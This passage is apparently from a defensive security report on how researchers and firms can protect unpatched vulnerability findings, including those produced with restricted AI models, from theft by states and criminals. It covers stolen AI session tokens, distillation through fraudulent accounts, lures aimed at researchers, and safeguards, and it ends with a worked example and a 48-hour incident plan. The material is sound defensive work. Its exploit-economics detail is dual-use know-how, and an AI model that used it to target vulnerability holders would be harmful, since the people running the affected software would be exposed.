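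Vulnerability reports can be worth stealing even after a fix exists. Mozilla usually keeps detailed reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

A victim that keeps good logs may notice the copying, but it cannot take the information back. It is also hard to tell whether a flaw used in a later attack was stolen, because other people often find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that had already been patched by the time Anthropic reported them. The thief cannot rely on a stolen flaw staying secret, because others may find it too.

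A state that wants exploits for only a few weeks can get them more cheaply from the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned fixes in this gap into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's own test, Mythos Preview produced its first exploit within an hour of a patch appearing, 18 days before the patched browser shipped. A state still has a reason to steal findings that have no fix, because they can stay useful much longer than exploits whose fixes are already on the way.

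### Evidence of demand

Criminals already trade stolen access to ordinary AI accounts. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes a collection of data, stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It included session tokens, which a website gives a browser after login to keep the user logged in. A thief who copies a valid token can enter the account without a password or a two-factor code.

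Okta, a company that manages logins, found 555 tokens of one type that were probably for AI services and 2,937 of an encrypted type that mostly came from OpenAI. Across the two types, 1,843 tokens had not expired when the data appeared. Okta also found 24 working API keys for AI-related services. An approved-network rule like GPT-6 Cyber's can defeat this kind of theft, and a new Chrome feature ties a token to one device.

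Okta's findings don't indicate that any of these accounts had restricted access. But malware that takes everything on an infected computer would take a restricted login too, and its operator might sell the login without knowing what it was.

Other buyers want access on a much larger scale. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories usually got access for illicit distillation through relay services, which opened thousands of accounts under invented names or used stolen API keys. Operators linked to Alibaba alone had 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Otto reports that their traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Closing individual accounts does little to stop a buyer who can open thousands. Invented names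 should be less useful in a programme that checks identity documents, which makes a verified holder's account more attractive to steal.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models, along with cheap open models.

China's intelligence service has also taken a public interest in restricted models. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in a September article about AI risks. He called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Western security agencies had been giving similar warnings about AI since June. Chen's ministry would be a natural choice to carry out a theft, but his article is not evidence that it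 planned one.

None of these accounts describes a state campaign that targeted organisations or people for their restricted access. The Chinese laboratories targeted Anthropic itself, and the criminals in Okta's data took whatever their malware found.

### Whether the holders are attractive targets

Uren argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, later went further, claiming that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos for download in April. After the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it.

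Their argument is a fairly convincing reason not to steal the use of a model, but it applies much less to stealing information about unfixed flaws. As good models spread, more organisations will hold long lists of flaws they have not yet fixed, whether or not they have restricted access. Members of the restricted programmes are more likely than most to have one already.

These lists may be more useful to states that lack China's resources. North Korea's hackers spent months befriending researchers in the hope of getting their exploits. States with their own researchers and models may have less need of the lists. Booz Allen Hamilton refers to reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous attack systems against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August.

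Even a state as capable as the one behind Duqu 2.0 would want to know which of its zero-days defenders had found, so it could use them soon or replace them.

A more serious objection is that the AI developer is a better target than its customers. It has stronger, unreleased models and records of what many customers do. A thief who copied a model could run it indefinitely without being logged or cut off. Anthropic also holds nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, including the confirmed ones it has not reported.

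The developer is probably also better defended, and a state can go after several targets. The six security firms that check Anthropic's findings must have copies of the findings they review, and maintainers have the reports sent to them. Some of those maintainers are volunteers with no security staff. A state could also reach security firms through their suppliers. Uren reports that in June 2026 hackers broke into the business software company Klue and used its connections to take data from at least five security firms' Salesforce accounts.

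The most attractive targets are therefore holders that know of many unfixed flaws in software that other people run, such as the six firms and large vendors whose customers install their own updates. A company that runs its own systems and fixes them quickly is less attractive, unless the state wants to attack those systems. An individual researcher with restricted access but no important findings has little that a state could not get elsewhere, but an attacker may not know that before breaking in.

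## How researchers and firms protect unreleased findings

Researchers and firms can make unreleased findings harder to steal, and they can hold fewer of them. Very little measured evidence exists on how well any protection works against a state, so the best guide is how past victims lost their secrets and what would have prevented it.

### Separate machines

When Weidemann exposed North Korea's fake researchers in 2021, he advised people who might be targets to use separate physical or virtual machines for browsing the web, talking to others in the field, accepting files from outsiders, and doing their own research. An attacker who takes over the machine used for outsiders' files then finds nothing worth stealing on it. A similar precaution saved Caceres, who opened the hackers' project in a clean virtual machine. Separate machines would also have limited the damage to people who caught malware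 just by reading the hackers' blog. Those victims were infected even though their browsers were up to date.

Virtual machines are cheap, but the software that separates them from the host computer has flaws too. Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models includes one in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, that could let code inside a virtual machine corrupt the host computer's memory. The list also includes flaws in Wireshark and ClamAV, which researchers use to examine network traffic and suspicious files. A hostile file could therefore attack the tool used to inspect it, so these tools belong on the untrusted machine as well.

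Some lures also check where they are running. The 2023 Acrobat exploit looked for signs of a virtual machine, and ChocoPoC looked for debugging tools. A researcher who sees a lure do nothing in a virtual machine may decide that it is safe and move it to a real computer. An old laptop with no accounts on it avoids this problem and is harder for malware to escape from. The main drawback is inconvenience. People who carry files between four machines all day will be tempted to connect them with a shared folder, which gives malware a way across.

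### Checking the collaborator and the code

A researcher can check a new collaborator's identity through a channel that the collaborator did not supply. If a recruiter writes on LinkedIn, the researcher can find the employer's phone number independently and ask for the recruiter. This check would have exposed the North Korean group UNC2970, whose accounts imitated real people.

Calling an employer to check someone's identity works less well against invented people. "James Willy" had no employer to call, but neither do many genuine researchers who work under pseudonyms, and refusing to deal with them would mean losing good colleagues. An introduction from a friend is not enough either, since a friend introduced Willy to Caceres. Asking whether the friend has met or worked with the person is a better check. Even a perfect identity check would not have helped YesWeHack, because the person who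 suggested the ChocoPoC exploit was probably an innocent user passing it on.

Researchers also need to check the code. The hidden command in the 2021 Visual Studio projects was in the project file, which anyone can open in a text editor. A researcher who read that file before building the project would have seen a command that did not belong there. YesWeHack avoided infection by reading the list of packages that the exploit required.

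Reading the code takes time, and it fails when the malicious part is compiled, as in ChocoPoC's skytext package. Microsoft recommended using an isolated environment whenever building untrusted projects or opening links or files from unknown people. This is sensible even after a careful reading, because people miss things.

### Hardware login keys

A hardware key is a small device that stores a secret and never reveals it. When the user logs in, the key checks that the website is the one where the user registered it, then uses the secret to answer a challenge from the site. A fake login page therefore gets nothing an attacker can use to log in. A hardware key would have stopped the Iranian group APT42 from logging in with the passwords and two-factor codes it collected on fake Gmail pages.

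CISA notes that industry and other partners keep encouraging organisations to adopt phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI requires them for its cyber programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that switches off passwords, shortens login sessions and alerts the user to each new login. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a passkey stored in a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026). Members without one return to the standard models. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, says a passkey kept in a physical key cannot be copied remotely, whereas some others sync through the cloud.

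Users who lose every key can be locked out, because OpenAI disables account recovery by email and text message and its support staff cannot restore access. Users therefore need at least one spare key.

The evidence for security keys doesn't come only from the FIDO Alliance, which has an interest in promoting them. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost control of a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. That is good evidence that keys protect against fake login pages, but an attacker may not need one. Malware can steal session tokens after a genuine login, as it did from the infected computers that Okta studied. FireEye's intruders registered their own phone, and an intruder could try to register an extra key in the same way.

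### Lockdown Mode

Apple's Lockdown Mode blocks most message attachments, disables some complex web technologies and prevents an iPhone from automatically joining insecure Wi-Fi networks, according to Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple products. Operation Triangulation began with a message attachment, so Lockdown Mode would probably have blocked it. The later exploit kit Coruna stopped running when it detected that the mode was on.

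MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) overstates its evidence in its headline. Apple said only that it was "not aware of" any successful attack by mercenary spyware on a device in this mode. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's security lab, said he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either. His statement matters because Amnesty, unlike Apple, has no product to defend. But both statements are about commercial spyware, and a state's own tools may be better at deleting their traces. Lockdown Mode is still worth using for anyone who holds valuable findings and can do without most attachments.

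### Who can read a firm's findings

A firm needs to limit who can read each entry in its bug tracker and record who does. An intruder used one privileged user's reused password to steal information about flaws from Mozilla's tracker, and Mozilla then cut both the number of privileged users and what each could do. Mozilla used its access records to identify the ten unfixed flaws the intruder had read about.

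Tight limits on who can see findings slow the work down, because engineers who cannot see one another's entries may fix the same mistake twice or miss a pattern. AI adds to the difficulty because it can find possible flaws faster than people can confirm them. Anthropic describes how one of its researchers and two colleagues each confirmed a Firefox flaw before the team reported it to Mozilla. By then Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla soon encouraged the team to send everything in bulk. A firm that handles findings in bulk will struggle to decide who should see each one.

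Permission settings can also fail. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in Gitea, a program teams use to host their own code, that let someone with a key for one project extract data from others. It is safer to keep the most dangerous findings in a separate system than to rely on permission settings in a shared one.

Encryption protects the data on a lost laptop or stolen drive, but it does much less against an implant, which can usually read whatever the user has unlocked. Encrypting each finding separately limits an intruder to the findings that somebody opens while the implant is there.

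### Holding fewer flaws

The number of flaws a team holds is roughly the number it finds each month multiplied by the number of months it keeps each one. A team that finds ten a month and keeps each for four months has about 40 at any time. Keeping each for only one month would reduce that to ten and require no new equipment.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the previous 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The company will aim to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner.

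A disclosure deadline does not guarantee a fix. If the vendor has no patch when the deadline arrives, publication ends the secrecy by revealing the flaw to everyone. The finder can also let the deadline slip. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a security firm, counted ten of Anthropic's findings that had passed 90 days without publication, with another 168 due the following month. Waiting may have been better for the software's users, but it meant the flaws were still worth stealing.

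Researchers should usually delete exploit code before they delete the report. Once the vendor has confirmed the flaw, a small test that triggers it is often enough to check the patch. If the full exploit has been deleted, a thief has to write a new one. The risk is that the vendor will underestimate the flaw, as F5 did when it mistook one for a simple crash, and the finder will no longer have the exploit to show that the flaw is more serious.

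### Isolated networks and insiders

Exploit work is safest on a network with no connection to the internet. Trenchant had one, and there is no public evidence that an outsider ever broke into it. But restricted AI models run on their makers' servers, so researchers cannot use them on an isolated network. They could run an open-weight model there instead, but in autumn 2026 such models were roughly half a year behind the best closed models in hacking ability. That lag may be acceptable to a firm whose exploits sell for millions, but probably not to one that mostly finds flaws and reports them quickly.

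Williams had permission to use Trenchant's network and carried the code out on a portable drive, so isolating the network did not stop him. A two-person rule might have stopped him, because it allows only one computer to copy files off the network and requires a second person's login for each copy. The logs should go to someone neither person manages, because Williams could see the network's logs and oversaw the employee running the inquiry into the leak.

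Requiring a second person's approval slows ordinary work, and it fails if that person approves everything without looking, as a subordinate of Williams's might have done. Reliable logs of who copied what also protect innocent employees. Trenchant fired a developer over a leak he denied, and such logs could have cleared him.

### New hires, suppliers and the firm's own network

North Koreans apply for remote jobs at security firms, so a firm needs to confirm that the person it interviewed is the person who starts work. A background check alone is not enough, since KnowBe4's North Korean hire passed one using a stolen American identity. Meeting new employees in person before giving them a laptop is much harder to fake, but it requires travel and rules out some good applicants. A cheaper precaution is to keep unreleased findings away from new staff for their first few months. KnowBe4's hire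 tried to plant malware almost immediately, but a more patient spy could wait until the restriction ended.

Supplier checks often consist of questionnaires, which probably would not have helped FireEye because SolarWinds did not know about the implant in its own update. A rule blocking Orion from the internet would have worked better, because the implant needed internet access and Orion did not. Firms can also check new laptops that other companies have handled, as SentinelOne did after hackers broke into the company that handled its hardware.

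Since some attacks will succeed, firms have to watch their own networks. Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation from odd traffic on its office Wi-Fi, and FireEye discovered the SolarWinds campaign because somebody followed up an alert about a second phone registered to an employee's account. Monitoring takes skilled people and produces many false alarms. It also misses traffic that does not pass through the firm's network, such as data sent by an infected phone over a mobile connection.

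### Accounts with restricted AI access

A thief who copies an ordinary API key can use it from anywhere until someone cancels it. Anthropic is phasing out such keys for its verified security users and recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, which leaves no permanent Anthropic key to steal. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains that a program authenticates with an identity it already has, such as one from a cloud provider, and receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions.

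An intruder who controls the computer running the program can still request new credentials, so the computer needs protection too. A company that manages the device can keep it updated and cut off its access when something looks wrong. These measures don't stop a legitimate user from sharing access, as a worker at an Anthropic contractor apparently did with Mythos Preview in April.

Reviewing usage logs might catch that kind of sharing if someone notices requests at odd hours or about software the firm does not work on, but the logs are incomplete. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic now lets companies retrieve transcripts of their staff's sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool. The transcripts leave out settings and automatic commands on the user's own computer, and any use of other companies' models.

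Logs of AI sessions are also worth stealing, because a transcript of a successful session may describe an unpatched flaw in full. Anthropic normally keeps this data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. In September it announced a middle option, which Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes as automated monitoring without data retention by Anthropic. Eligible customers would be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic would then hold fewer copies, but customers would have to guard the transcripts themselves.

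A team should not store findings in the AI account that produced them. The team can copy each finding to a separate system with a different login, then delete the conversation from the account's history. Someone who takes over the account will then see only the latest work, though the AI company may still have a copy of the deleted conversations.

### What to keep quiet about

Glasswing's original secrecy rules protected its partners but disadvantaged organisations outside the programme. A letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer pointed out that many of those organisations had flaws of their own. Quartz (2026) reported that American banks with access to Mythos were already passing findings to smaller banks without access.

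Firms can share findings and methods through an industry group without saying which model or programme they came from. This keeps membership confidential, which does other people very little harm, and avoids the much greater harm that can come from keeping quiet about a flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a fingerprint calculated from the text, so that it can prove what it has found without revealing it. Nobody can work out the finding from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match. The public ledger of these hashes had 7,349 entries in November. Until the software's maintainers hear about a flaw, its entry shows only the hash and a date.

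### An example: two people and 40 flaws

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, know of 40 unpatched flaws in software from 12 vendors. They have reported 30 of the flaws and written working exploits for six. Each researcher handles six vendors and 20 flaws.

| Material | Where it is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| List of flaws by code number, with urgency and vendors' emergency contacts | On paper, one copy each | Both |
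| Reports and tests for Ana's 20 flaws | Ana's research computer, encrypted separately | Ana |
| Reports and tests for Ben's 20 flaws | Ben's research computer, encrypted separately | Ben |
| Six exploits | A laptop that never goes online | Only both together, each with half the passphrase |
| Backup of everything | Encrypted drive in a bank box | Only both together |
| Hashes of all 40 reports | With their lawyer | Anyone, safely |

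They use two more laptops for email and browsing, another for files from strangers, and keep a clean spare in a drawer. That makes seven computers for two people, though old ones will do for several of these jobs. They use the AI model from their research computers and move any exploit it helps them write to the offline laptop the same day. They send reports through vendors' web forms because emailing them would leave copies of the findings in a sent-mail folder.

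An attacker who infects an email laptop or the laptop used for strangers' files gets none of the 40 reports. One who infects Ana's research computer gets at most 20, and fewer if she opens only some of them before noticing the infection. A drawback is that Ana cannot answer a vendor's question about the flaws Ben found if he falls ill, so their lawyer keeps a sealed copy of each passphrase.

### The first 48 hours after a suspected theft

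One morning Ana notices that her research computer has been contacting an unfamiliar server. She and Ben will have to act before they know what happened. Even with its many security researchers, Condon and Rudis' company, Rapid7, took until 5 February 2021 to finish checking whether the campaign Google exposed on 25 January had affected it.

1. **Hour 0 to 1.** Ana disconnects the computer from the network but leaves it running, because an implant like Duqu 2.0's exists only in memory. This may warn the intruder. A large firm might watch for a while first, but two people cannot contain an active intruder. Ana tells Ben in person, in case her phone is also infected.
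2. **Hours 1 to 4.** Ben copies the computer's memory to an external drive. They delete nothing, since Caceres had little to give the FBI after he deleted his virtual machine. From the spare laptop, they end every login session, cancel the AI credentials and look for keys or phones they did not register. They ask the AI company to suspend the account and preserve its records.
3. **Hours 4 to 12.** Unless the logs clearly show otherwise, they assume that the thief has all 20 of Ana's flaws and any exploits she wrote on that computer. Five of the 20 are still unreported, so they report those at once. They then rank the rest, putting flaws with exploits and flaws that need no login at the top.
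4. **Hours 12 to 24.** They phone the six vendors, which takes about three hours at half an hour each. They tell each vendor which reports the thief may have, and ask for a temporary workaround, a date for the fix and a search for signs of attack. If a vendor does not answer, they go to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic's policy normally allows 15 days before that step, which is far too long after a theft.
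5. **Hours 24 to 48.** They report the theft to the police and the national cybersecurity agency, and hire an investigator if they can afford one. They search their network records for other contacts with the same server and check their remaining computers. Once they have copies of the evidence, they wipe and rebuild the infected computer, as Microsoft advised victims in 2021. If a stranger's file was to blame, they warn other researchers about it.

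Researchers and firms do not publish the flaws in their unreleased findings because, unlike the flaws FireEye's stolen tools exploited, these have no patches. Deciding how long to give vendors to fix them is harder. Anthropic aims for seven days when somebody is already exploiting a flaw, but its policy does not mention flaws that have been stolen but not yet used.

It is reasonable to ask a vendor for a patch within seven days when a stolen flaw has a working exploit, since the thief has every reason to use it before the patch arrives. Some vendors will be unable to meet that deadline; PHP's developers needed more than two months in 2026. A rushed patch can also break the software or fix the flaw only partly. In such cases, a workaround that customers can apply immediately is more useful than a promise of a faster patch.

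Condon and Rudis recommended that firms rehearse attacks like North Korea's. Ana and Ben can do this in an afternoon. Ana pretends her computer and phone are gone, and Ben tries to reach all 12 vendors using only the spare laptop, spare login key and paper list.
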